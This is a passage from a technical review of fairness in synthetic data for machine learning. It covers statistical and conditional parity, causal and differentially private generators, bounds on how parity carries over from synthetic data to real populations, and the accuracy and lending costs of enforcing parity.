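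To achieve parity, the developer cuts every link between the label and a variable that depends on S in the real population. Van Breugel and colleagues proved that this works for the best possible predictor, which uses only the variables that still carry information about the label in the synthetic data. These variables are independent of S in the real population, so any prediction based on them is too.

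The proof succeeds where the argument for FairGAN fails, because it requires the features to be independent of S in the real population, not just in the synthetic one. But it assumes that the graph correctly shows which variables depend on S, that the generator has learned the real distribution, and that the user has enough data and a flexible enough model to find the best predictor.

The user must also want the best predictor. Abroshan, Khalili and Elliott point out in *Counterfactual Fairness in Synthetic Data Generation* that a user can always build an unfair model, whatever the data look like, for instance by accepting only men. Fair synthetic data can ensure a fair model only if the user pursues accuracy.

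In the example population, test scores differ between the groups, so parity requires cutting the link from the test to the label. Everyone in the synthetic data then has a 47% chance of a favourable label, whatever their score. Parity is guaranteed, but only because nothing in the data predicts the label any more.

Adult has more features, but the cuts to the causal links are still severe. Van Breugel and colleagues removed income's links to occupation, working hours, type of employer, education, family relationship, marital status and sex. They trained small neural networks on the synthetic records and tested them on 2,000 real records, repeating the experiment ten times.

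| Training data | Parity gap on real people | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.180 | 0.807 |
| DECAF, no links cut | 0.198 | 0.781 |
| DECAF, only the direct link from sex cut | 0.054 | 0.765 |
| DECAF, all links cut as parity requires | 0.001 | 0.672 |

The full cut nearly eliminated the gap and lowered the AUROC by 0.109. Later evidence does not support the apparent advantage of cutting only the direct link. In the experiment by Golob and colleagues, cutting only that link narrowed the gap on Adult by only about 0.02 in DECAF and three related GANs. Their experiment also covered race and country of birth and used a different classifier, which may explain part of the difference in results.

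Golob and colleagues also showed that the full cut works with other kinds of generator. These are their results for Adult, with both measures taken on real people:

| Type of generator | Gap before the cut | Gap after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from noisy counts of column pairs | 0.210 | 0.103 | 0.794 | 0.640 |
| Causal GANs, including DECAF | 0.164 | 0.018 | 0.770 | 0.535 |
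| Causal diffusion models | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.805 | 0.493 |
| TabPFN with a causal graph | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.846 | 0.489 |

In the bottom three rows, the classifiers rank people about as well as random guessing, so their small gaps mean little. To find out how much of the improvement came from lost accuracy, Golob and colleagues scrambled labels in uncut synthetic data from 11 datasets until classifiers lost as much AUROC as they had with the cut. This noise alone reduced the gap 98% as much as the full cut did with TabPFN and 96% as much with diffusion models, so cutting causal links achieved little more than random label errors would have.

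One practical argument for changing the generator remains. A publisher cannot control how people use a table after releasing it, and users may skip any fairness correction they have to apply themselves. Golob and colleagues observe that if the publisher cuts a causal link in the generator, the change stays with the data. The labels that quantile matching redraws also stay with the data.

### Conditional statistical parity

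The full cut is so costly because parity treats every difference between the groups as unacceptable. Conditional statistical parity allows differences that certain admissible factors explain. If R stands for these factors, it requires Ŷ to be independent of S among people with the same value of R:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=A, R=r) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=B, R=r) for every r.

Van Breugel and colleagues illustrate conditional parity with university admissions. A university may admit a smaller share of women than men because more women apply to its competitive courses, even though each course admits both sexes at the same rate. Admissions then violate statistical parity but satisfy conditional parity if course choice is the admissible factor.

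With no admissible factors, the criterion is the same as statistical parity. With every feature admissible, it requires only that people with identical features have the same chance of selection whatever their group. In between, a rule that satisfies conditional parity can still have a parity gap, equal to

Σ P(Ŷ=1 | R=r) [P(R=r | S=A) − P(R=r | S=B)],

where the sum runs over the values of R. This gap comes entirely from differences in the admissible factors. If the test in the example is admissible, the rule that selects all high scorers satisfies conditional parity exactly and keeps its gap of 0.30.

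The result therefore depends on which factors someone treats as admissible. Van Breugel and colleagues contrast a résumé, through which education may properly affect hiring, with a postcode, through which race may affect lending. Many cases are less clear, and researchers do not always agree. Golob and colleagues use three sets of roles for the COMPAS data, two of which allow the number of previous offences to explain differences between races. Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026), in *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*, treat the number of previous offences as inadmissible and accept only age.

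Conditional parity usually requires cutting fewer causal links. On the Adult dataset, van Breugel and colleagues treated occupation, working hours, type of employer and education as admissible, and cut the links from sex, marital status and family relationship. The parity gap on real people was 0.039, and the AUROC was 0.769, compared with 0.672 after the full cut.

Golob and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. With causal diffusion models, the parity gap on Adult also fell to 0.039, but the AUROC dropped from 0.805 to 0.622. Scrambling the labels closed 75% as much of the gap as the cut did with diffusion models, and 82% as much with TabPFN. The selective cut therefore reduced the gap more than noise did, but most of its effect still came from lost accuracy.

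### PreFair and PrivCI

Two generators combine conditional parity with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can influence the published data. Both build on MST (maximum spanning tree). MST adds noise to counts of the values in each column, then selects strongly related pairs of columns until the pairs link all the columns in a tree. It also adds noise to the counts for these pairs, fits a model to all the noisy counts, and samples synthetic records from the model.

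In a tree, exactly one path connects any two columns. If the path between the sensitive attribute and the label passes through an admissible factor, the two are independent in the model once that factor is known. PreFair (2023) enforces this by ruling out certain pairs of columns before or while building the tree. Ghahramanpour and Milani argue that this can produce a needlessly poor tree. Their generator, PrivCI, checks each candidate pair as the tree grows. It excludes only pairs that would complete a forbidden path, and favours the most strongly related of the rest.

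Ghahramanpour and Milani compared PrivCI with PreFair at several levels of privacy. They trained logistic regressions on the synthetic data and tested them on real records held back from training. The table shows PrivCI's average result minus PreFair's. PrivCI did better on AUROC where the difference is positive, and on equalized odds where it is negative.

| Dataset | Difference in AUROC | Difference in equalized-odds gap |
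|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| COMPAS | +0.089 | +0.013 |
| Dutch Census | +0.041 | −0.022 |
| German Credit | +0.050 | −0.013 |
| Law School | +0.102 | −0.053 |

PrivCI predicted better on every dataset except Adult, where the two generators chose similar trees. The differences in equalized odds were statistically significant only on the Dutch and Law School data. Both generators reduced the dependence between group and label given the admissible factors far more than ordinary MST did, with no significant difference between the two.

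Ghahramanpour and Milani measured conditional independence only in the synthetic labels. For the classifiers, they reported equalized odds, which is a different criterion, so these results do not establish conditional parity in real decisions. They also acknowledge that independence in the data does not guarantee fairness in a model trained on it.

A tree can meet PrivCI's condition and still lead to unfair decisions. On Adult, the PrivCI paper treats occupation as admissible and marital status as inadmissible. Suppose the tree links sex to occupation, occupation to marital status, and marital status to income. The only path from sex to income passes through occupation, so the tree is allowed. In the synthetic data, men and women in the same occupation are equally likely to be married. A classifier trained on these records learns to use marital status to predict income. If men in a real occupation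 are more likely to be married than women in it, the classifier will select the men more often.

DECAF's rule would prevent this by cutting the link between marital status and income, because among real people in the same occupation, marital status depends on sex. PrivCI checks only the tree it uses to generate the data.

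## What carries over to the real population

A developer can measure a model's parity gap on synthetic data, but what matters is its gap on real people. For a fixed model, the two gaps can differ only if some group's features are distributed differently in the synthetic data than in the real population. Labels affect what the model learns, but after training its selection rates depend only on the features, and on S if the model uses it.

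### A bound on the real gap

Let r(x) again be the probability that a rule selects a person with features x. Moving from the synthetic data to the real population changes the rule's selection rate in group s by

Σ r(x) [P(X=x | S=s) − Q(X=x | S=s)].

This sum is largest for a rule that selects everyone whose features are more common in the real group than in the synthetic one, and nobody else. It then equals the total variation distance between the group's real and synthetic features. Call this distance d_A for group A and d_B for group B. No rule's selection rate in a group can change by more than the group's distance, so

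real gap ≤ synthetic gap + d_A + d_B.

The bound also covers rules that use S, because everyone in a group has the same S.

In the example population, 60% of A and 30% of B score high. Random assignment of S gives both synthetic groups 45% high scorers, so each distance is 0.15. The rule that selects all high scorers has no gap on the synthetic data, and the bound on its real gap is 0 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. Its real gap is exactly that. Other constructions divide the same 0.30 differently:

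| Synthetic data | Synthetic gap | d_A | d_B | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S assigned at random | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| S and Y drawn independently, then X | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Labels changed, features and groups kept | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The bottom row describes methods such as quantile matching. If the generator is perfect, any rule has the same gap on the synthetic records as on real people, so a developer can at least see the problem before using the model.

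With random assignment, d_A + d_B equals the total variation distance between the feature distributions of the two real groups, whatever the groups' sizes. That distance is also the largest real gap that any rule based on features could have, so the bound doesn't exclude any gap that was otherwise possible.

A model trained for accuracy usually has a smaller gap than the bound allows. On Adult, the distance between men's and women's features is at least 0.69, because the rule that guesses sex from the other features has a gap of that size. The income classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained after random assignment had gaps of about 0.16.

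### From label parity to real decisions

Abroshan and colleagues tried to derive a guarantee from label parity. They define fair synthetic data as the distribution closest to the real one among those that meet a chosen fairness criterion, and support this definition with three propositions about statistical parity.

The first proposition covers only the synthetic data. Suppose the label gap in that data is at most δ and the model misclassifies a share ε of the records. In each group, the selection rate differs from the base rate by at most the model's error rate in that group. If the groups are equal in size, the model's gap is therefore at most δ + 2ε.

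The printed formula gives too low a bound when the groups differ in size. Suppose that B makes up 10% of the records, the labels satisfy parity, and the model's only errors are wrongly selecting 20% of B. Then ε is 0.02 and the gap is 0.20, but the formula's bound is only 0.11. A safe bound is δ + ε/m, where m is the smaller group's share of the records.

The second proposition states that if the total variation distance between the full real and synthetic distributions is at most D, the model's error rate on real people is at most ε + 2D. The tighter bound ε + D also holds, because being wrong is a single event and its probability differs by at most D between the two distributions.

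The third proposition carries parity over to the real population, but its printed statement mixes up P and its synthetic counterpart. It describes the parity assumption as one about the synthetic distribution, writes it with the symbol for the real one, and then draws its conclusion about the synthetic one. The surrounding text makes the intention clear: a model with a small gap on synthetic data should have a small gap on real people if the two distributions are close. When the group shares are the same in both, d_A + d_B is at most D/m. Putting the pieces together gives

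real gap ≤ δ + ε/m + D/m.

With random assignment in the example, δ is 0, ε is 0.20, D is 0.15 and m is 0.5. The guarantee is 0 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, more than twice the true gap.

A better model or a better generator would not help much. No model can predict more than 80% of the labels in the example correctly, so the 0.40 remains. D cannot be small, because the developer has to change the distribution to create label parity. If the real label gap is g and the group shares stay the same, exact label parity requires D to be at least m × g, so D/m is at least g. The three propositions together can therefore never guarantee a real gap smaller than the label gap the developer wanted to remove.

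This limit arises because D also measures changes in the labels, which do not affect a finished model's selection rates. The distances d_A and d_B exclude labels, so they give a tighter bound for a developer who can measure the model's gap on the synthetic data.

The experiment in the same paper uses records of 21,790 law students to examine counterfactual fairness, not to test the propositions. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if they had belonged to another group.

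### When only the base rates change

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. By the selection-rate identity, it selects a fraction 0.2 + 0.6b of a group with base rate b. If a developer gives both synthetic groups the same base rate, parity holds whatever that rate is. On a real population with base rates of 0.56 in A and 0.38 in B, the model selects 53.6% of A and 42.8% of B, a gap of 10.8 percentage points (0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108). People with the same group and label have the same features in both populations, so the gap comes entirely from the base rates.

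*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses changes of this kind. Its example is a hospital that trains a model on data from 2019 and still uses it in 2023, when a disease has become more common in one group. The same mathematics applies to moving from synthetic data, where S and Y are drawn independently, to the real population.

Because the features within each cell stay the same, so do the true and false positive rates. A model that satisfies equalized odds before the change still satisfies it afterwards. For parity, write J for a group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. When the group's base rate changes, its selection rate changes by J times as much. A model that satisfies parity before the change therefore satisfies it afterwards only if

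J_A × (change in A's base rate) = J_B × (change in B's base rate).

An uninformative model, with J equal to zero in both groups, always meets this condition. An informative one meets it only if the two changes happen to be in the right proportion. If J is the same in both groups, both base rates must change by the same number of percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan also say that parity survives if both base rates change by the same factor, but this does not follow from their theorem. With J at 0.6 in both groups, doubling base rates of 0.2 and 0.4 would open a gap of 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.12.

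If a developer generates data with label parity and keeps the real overall base rate, both synthetic groups have a base rate between the two real ones. Moving to the real population then raises the base rate of one group and lowers that of the other, so J_A and J_B would need opposite signs to meet the condition. A model that does better than random guessing in both groups therefore cannot satisfy statistical parity on both the synthetic data and the real population.

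In the example, J is 0.58 in A and 0.53 in B. Replacing the common base rate of 0.47 with the real base rates widens the gap by 0.58 × 0.09 + 0.53 × 0.09 = 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.30.

### Correcting for the real base rates

Asiaee and Aryan also proposed a correction, TAP-GPPS, for use when the new population has no labels yet. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate from people's features and groups.
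2. Multiply each person's predicted odds by a constant for their group, so that the predictions match the new base rate.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that the selection rates are equal, and pick the common rate with the lowest estimated error.

One way to do the first step is to solve the selection-rate identity for the base rate. If a model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 selects 53.6% of the new people in A, their base rate must be (0.536 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.56.

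In a simulation, the two groups' base rates changed from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3. These are averages over ten runs, with the equalized-odds gap defined as the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates:

| | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| Group thresholds, predictions not corrected | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
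| TAP-GPPS | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 |

The new thresholds accounted for nearly all of the improvement. An advantage of 0.003 is small compared with a standard deviation of more than 0.01 between runs. This is unsurprising, since anyone who knows real people's features and groups can equalise selection rates directly, without knowing any labels. The estimated base rates are more useful for predicting how many errors each choice of thresholds will cause.

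On the Adult data, resampled to base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, TAP-GPPS reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.821. With closer base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, it reduced the gap from 0.149 to 0.004, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

The correction requires S when the decision is made and applies a different threshold to each group, which is disparate treatment. In the simulation, it also made the equalized-odds gap five times as large.

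A developer cannot reliably estimate the real groups' base rates from their selection rates if the only labelled data have a randomly assigned S. In the example, the developer would measure a true positive rate of 0.77 and a false positive rate of 0.17 in both synthetic groups. Combining these with the real selection rates of 0.60 and 0.30 would give base rates of 0.72 and 0.22, but the true ones are 0.56 and 0.38. The method requires the features to have the same distribution within each combination of group and label in both datasets, and random assignment changes that distribution.

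### Guarantees for every population, or for nearby ones

The idea that one dataset could guarantee fairness wherever it is used predates most fair generators. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues proposed fair representations, in which a trusted party transforms the data once and any classifier trained on the result is supposed to be fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee statistical parity for every classifier trained on it.

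The proof is short. Suppose that a rule selects some people and rejects others. Then it must select some possible person in one group and reject some possible person in the other. If half the population is like the first person and half is like the second, the rule selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the gap is 1. In the example, this is a population where everyone in A scores high and everyone in B scores low. Only rules that treat everybody alike satisfy parity on every population, and a representation that permits only those rules is useless.

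The theorem concerns the worst-case population, which a bank or university may never encounter. Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve parity, but they argue that such knowledge is rare because applicants differ between university programmes, bank branches and years.

One of their illustrations is less convincing. It compares a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. But a rule that selects 30% of each group satisfies parity whatever the groups' sizes. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that a rule satisfies parity if and only if its overall selection rate stays the same when the groups' shares of the population change and nothing else does. A rule that satisfies parity on the training set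 therefore fails at the branch only if the people within a group are different too.

A data representation cannot always guarantee equalized odds for every use of a dataset, either. Two different labels, such as repaying a loan and keeping a job, may apply to the same people, with base rates that differ across groups for at least one label. Lechner and colleagues proved that if a representation allows perfect prediction of both labels in this case, some classifier built on it must violate equalized odds for one of them.

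A more modest aim is a guarantee for all populations close to the observed one. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) calculate the largest gap a model could have on any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. They had found that ordinary measurements of the gap varied widely across 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from a dataset, even when the model stayed the same.

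The certificate doesn't cover a change from synthetic data with label parity to a real population without it, however large a distance is allowed. The distance is infinite if anyone's group or label changes, so every population the certificate covers has the same base rates as the data. An auditor interested only in statistical parity could avoid this by leaving the labels out of the distance, since selection rates don't depend on them.

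### Fair training with the wrong label gap

A developer may also train a model under a fairness constraint that pushes the groups' selection rates together on the training data. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the correlation between label and sensitive attribute differs between the training data and the population where the model is used. If the group sizes and the overall base rate stay fixed, this correlation is proportional to the label gap.

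The proposed method estimates the new label gap from a sample of people, resamples the training cells to match it, and then trains under the constraint. The comparisons were training on the original data and reweighing first, which makes S and Y independent. The main tests used test records resampled so that the label gap was half that of the original training data. The table gives the largest difference between any group's selection rate and the overall rate. For two groups of equal size, that is half the parity gap.

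| Test data and training algorithm | Original data | Reweighed data | Label gap matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Fairness Constraints | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Simulated, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Simulated, FairBatch | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, Fairness Constraints | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, FairBatch | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
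| Adult, Fairness Constraints | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Adult, Adversarial Debiasing | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Adult, FairBatch | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

Starting from label parity led to a larger disparity than starting from the original data in eight of the nine comparisons. In a further simulation, Roh and colleagues changed people's group membership instead of resampling, and starting from label parity did better with two of the three algorithms.

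A likely reason reweighing did worse, at least on the simulated data and COMPAS, is that parity lowers accuracy less when the labels satisfy it too. With FairBatch, for example, the model trained on reweighed simulated data was 86% accurate, and the one trained on the original data was 82% accurate. A more accurate model usually has a larger J, so the same change in base rates produces a larger gap. The size of the change in the label gap cannot explain why reweighing did worse, because the test gap was halfway between the original gap and zero, so both sets of training data differed from it by the same amount.

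These tests mostly simulate a fall in correlation, because Roh and colleagues expected training data to be more biased than the population where a model is later used. When S is generated independently of Y, the correlation instead rises from zero in the training data to a higher value in the real population. In the closest experiment, reported in an appendix, they raised the label gap in the simulated test data to as much as 150% of the training gap. Training with FairBatch alone could no longer reach a low disparity, because the training data was less biased than the test data. Matching the label gap first restored a low disparity but somewhat reduced accuracy. This experiment tested an increase in the gap, but not an increase from zero.

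The remedy implies that a user who receives synthetic data with label parity should restore the real label gap before training a model to satisfy parity on real people. This works if the developer drew S and Y independently and then generated the features, because the features within each cell are still realistic. It works less well when S is random. In the example, restoring the real base rates would give 50% high scorers in A and 40% in B, still far from the real 60% and 30%.

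### Evidence from other places and years

Synthetic data that perfectly match one population may still be a poor guide to another. The bound adds two distances, one between the synthetic data and the population they are meant to match, and one between that population and the one where the model is later used. Either difference can cause a loss of parity, and census data show how large the loss from the second can be.

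Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built new datasets from a large annual US Census Bureau survey, covering every state from 2014 to 2018. In their main task, the label is favourable if a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model on one state, set separate thresholds by race so that it satisfied parity there, and tested it on the other 49. The parity gap and the accuracy both varied substantially from state to state. A model that satisfied parity in its training state could violate it in others, and no simple pattern predicted which ones.

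The choice of population matters even when a model is not moved to a new one. With thresholds set for the whole country, the gap between white and Black people fell from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. Setting thresholds state by state gave higher accuracy (80.2%) and a national gap of 0.6 points in favour of Black people. Thresholds set for the whole country can still leave gaps in individual states, because those gaps can cancel out in the national average. The fair representation method of Zemel and colleagues reduced the national gap only to 16.6 points, or to 14.0 when Ding and colleagues applied it in each state.

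Taturyan and colleagues (2026) still found drift between states when they trained models on Californian income data and tested them on 11 other states. With two standard ways of enforcing parity, the overall selection rate fell below its target in states with a larger share of white residents. If parity had held and people of the same race had been alike everywhere, the rate would have been the same in every state. Differences between people of the same race in different states can also cause this drift, so it does not by itself measure the parity gap.

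The paper's own method, STABLE, combines models trained for many different mixes of groups and keeps the overall selection rate near a fixed target. Its selection rate stayed closest to the target in all 11 states, though it didn't match the target exactly. On the Adult dataset, STABLE lost more accuracy than the other methods when all of them had to reach a very small parity gap.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) also trains on California data, but predicts who has public health insurance. Three existing fairness methods gave nearly the same results as an ordinary SVM in all eight test states. This is a weak test of whether fairness carries over, because coverage rates were already very similar across racial groups, so the methods had little to correct.

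Parity has held up better over short periods than from place to place. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the parity gap hardly changed, and models that satisfied parity in 2014 still did in 2018.

Statistical parity did not fully carry over to data collected two decades later. Roh and colleagues trained models under parity constraints on the Adult dataset, from 1994, and tested them on income data from the 2010s. The largest difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate was between 0.10 and 0.14, depending on the algorithm. This difference fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 when they first adjusted the training data to match the newer label gap, which they estimated from 1,000 recent records.

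Part of the change is in the label. An income of $50,000 was in the top quarter in 1994, but by 2018 about 37% of the people in the newer dataset earned more than that. A generator fitted to Adult today would reproduce a label that no longer marks the top quarter of earners, whether or not its output satisfied parity.

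## What equal selection rates leave out

A model can select the same share of every group in the real population and still make poor decisions about one of them. In the example population, the rule that selects all high scorers selects 60% of A and 30% of B. A decision-maker who knows each person's group can close this gap by also selecting three sevenths of B's low scorers by lottery. Low scorers make up 70% of B, so the lottery adds 0.7 × 3/7 = 30% of the group and raises B's selection rate to 60%, the same as A's.

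| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of selected people with Y=1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| False positive rate | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Parity compares only selection rates. Half of the people selected from B are high scorers, 80% of whom have Y=1, and half are low scorers, 20% of whom do, so 50% of those selected from B have Y=1. Before the change, the figure was 80% in both groups.

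### Careful selection in one group, careless selection in the other

The lottery at least includes all of B's high scorers. A rule that filled B's 60% with only low scorers would also satisfy parity, although only 20% of the people it selected from B would succeed. Dwork and colleagues called it a self-fulfilling prophecy when a decision-maker selects unqualified members of a group and later cites their failures as a reason to exclude the group. They mention firms where auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews but nobody takes much care to invite the best ones.

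A selection process can meet statistical parity and still choose the wrong people from one group, even without malice. Hardt and colleagues point out that a model with little training data about one group may select unqualified people from that group while selecting qualified people from the other. Ignoring group membership can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues imagine a culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the rest of society does the opposite. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent in finance could hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the best people in one.

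One reply is that parity was never meant to be the only requirement. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) recommends choosing the most useful rule among those that satisfy parity, which excludes random or malicious selection. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) adds that such a rule can preserve the ranking within each group, so that, for example, female students with the same rank receive consistent predictions.

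This works for a decision-maker who wants good results and can rank both groups reliably. It doesn't help when data about one group are too scarce to rank its members, and it assumes good faith, which Dwork and colleagues were unwilling to do. It also doesn't remove the difference between 80% and 50% in the example. The test cannot distinguish one low scorer in B from another, so no rule that selects 60% of the group can do better. Someone who looked only at the success rates of selected people might conclude that members of B are less reliable, even though people with the same score are equally likely to succeed in either group.

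### A lower bound on errors

Parity also has a cost in accuracy that no algorithm can avoid when base rates differ. Let b_A and b_B be the base rates, e_A and e_B the error rates in the two groups, and r the common selection rate. Within a group, the selection rate can differ from the base rate only if the model gets some people wrong, so

|r − b_A| ≤ e_A and |r − b_B| ≤ e_B.

The distance between b_A and b_B is at most the sum of their distances from r. Therefore

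e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − b_B|.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this bound and notes that at least one group's error rate must be at least half the base-rate difference. It also shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. For example, if everyone in one group has Y=1 and everyone in the other has Y=0, a model that selects everybody satisfies parity with error rates of 0 and 1, which sum to the difference in base rates. If a parity gap of g remains, the same argument gives a bound of |b_A − b_B| − g.

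In the example, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.18. Under parity they add up to 0.58. They already add up to 0.40 under the rule that selects only high scorers, because the test is imperfect, and the whole increase from 0.40 to 0.58 is in group B's error rate.

The bound also means that a perfect predictor can satisfy parity only if the groups have equal base rates. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because a lender who approved exactly the people who would repay could hardly be accused of discrimination. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both allow such a lender. They also reward better prediction, because error under either criterion can fall to zero as a model approaches perfection, whereas error under parity cannot fall below the bound.

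Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost in practice using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They calculated the profit of a lender that makes money on a group of borrowers if more than 82% of them avoid default. Choosing the most profitable threshold for each race gave the maximum profit, and a single threshold for everyone gave 99.3% of it. Equal opportunity gave 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and parity 69.8%. Among people who would not default, Black people had more difficulty qualifying for loans than others when there was no fairness requirement, and less difficulty under parity.

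These figures describe a lender's profit, which a regulator may be willing to reduce. They also depend on the assumption that default, as the credit bureau recorded it, is the right measure of who deserves a loan.

### Parity and equalized odds

By the selection-rate identity, a model that satisfies equalized odds has a parity gap equal to the label gap times (TPR − FPR). If the base rates differ, the parity gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the model is no more likely to select a qualified person than an unqualified one. A useful model therefore cannot satisfy both equalized odds and statistical parity in this case.

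If two groups have the same selection rate but different base rates, then selection, rejection or both must also imply a different chance of Y=1 in each group. If a model selects a share r of a group, the group's base rate is r times the share of selected people with Y=1, plus (1 − r) times the share of rejected people with Y=1. If r and both of these shares were the same in the two groups, the base rates would be equal too.

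In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer removes demographic information from a model. A neural network converts a person's features into an internal set of numbers, called a representation, before it makes a prediction. Many developers try to give these representations the same distribution in every group, which guarantees parity if the rest of the model doesn't use the sensitive attribute. Parikh and colleagues did this on five tabular datasets and two sets of chest X-ray labels, after discarding half of the Y=1 cases in the group with the lower base rate to widen the difference in base rates.

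| | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, after removal | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Equalized-odds gap, after removal | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Dutch Census | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
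| COMPAS | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The parity gap nearly disappeared in every task. The equalized-odds gap widened in four tasks and narrowed in three, so removing demographic information sometimes creates a new disparity. This mixed result is consistent with the algebra, which implies only that the equalized-odds gap cannot be zero, not that it must grow. The gap can narrow because an ordinary model may already have very unequal error rates. In the example, selecting 60% of each group narrows the difference in true positive rates from 0.23 to 0.07, while the false positive rate goes from being 0.18 higher in A to 0.21 higher in B.

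The difference between groups in the share of selected people who had Y=1 did grow in all seven tasks. On the Dutch data, it rose from 0.27 to 0.63.

Parikh and colleagues also tried matching representations only among people with the same label, which aims for equalized odds rather than parity. This reduced the equalized-odds gap to between 0.01 and 0.08 in six of the seven tasks. The exception was Communities and Crime, where one group had very few records. In all seven, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of the ordinary model's. Parity gaps of 0.04 to 0.40 remained. Because they had enlarged the differences in base rates, enforcing parity would probably do less harm on the original data.

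### When the people selected go on to fail

A loan that someone cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this by tracking credit scores after a bank's decision. Repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A policy does "active harm" to a group if it lowers the group's average score.

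In the example, suppose that Y=1 means repayment, which adds 75 points to a credit score, and that default takes away 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A loan raises a borrower's expected credit score only if the probability of repayment, p, is above two thirds. High test scorers repay 80% of the time and gain 30 points on average from a loan, while low scorers repay 20% of the time and lose 105. If the bank lends only to high scorers, the average credit score rises by 0.6 × 30 = 18 points in A and 0.3 × 30 = 9 points in B. If it lends to 60% of each group, A still gains 18 points, but B's average changes by 9 − 0.3 × 105 = −22.5 points, so the gap between the groups grows by 40.5 points instead of 9.

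Liu and colleagues worked out when statistical parity in lending lowers a disadvantaged group's average credit score. They assumed that a bank needs better odds of repayment to gain from a loan than a borrower does, since the bank loses the whole loan in a default and earns only interest otherwise. A bank that maximises profit without a parity requirement then never lowers a group's average score. Parity can lower the disadvantaged group's average if lending to that group at the rate the bank would choose for the other group would lower it, and if the disadvantaged group is small enough. Size matters because the bank loses more by changing its lending to the larger group, so it satisfies parity mainly by lending more to the smaller one.

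Equal opportunity can also do active harm. Liu and colleagues describe a class of cases in which it avoids harm that parity causes, and others in which the reverse is true. Equal opportunity may also lead the bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This happens when the group has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate. Parity never has this effect on the group with the lower selection rate.

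The argument depends on accurate scores. If a bank underestimates how often members of the disadvantaged group repay, it lends them too little under any of these policies, and Liu and colleagues showed that parity then does harm in fewer circumstances. In the example, if B's low scorers repaid 70% of the time, each would gain 7.5 points on average from a loan. The model also leaves out any lasting damage from a refusal, and including it would strengthen the case for lending more. If a bank can predict the effects of its loans, Liu and colleagues suggest that it directly choose the lending policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit, rather than apply either criterion.

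### Making one group worse off

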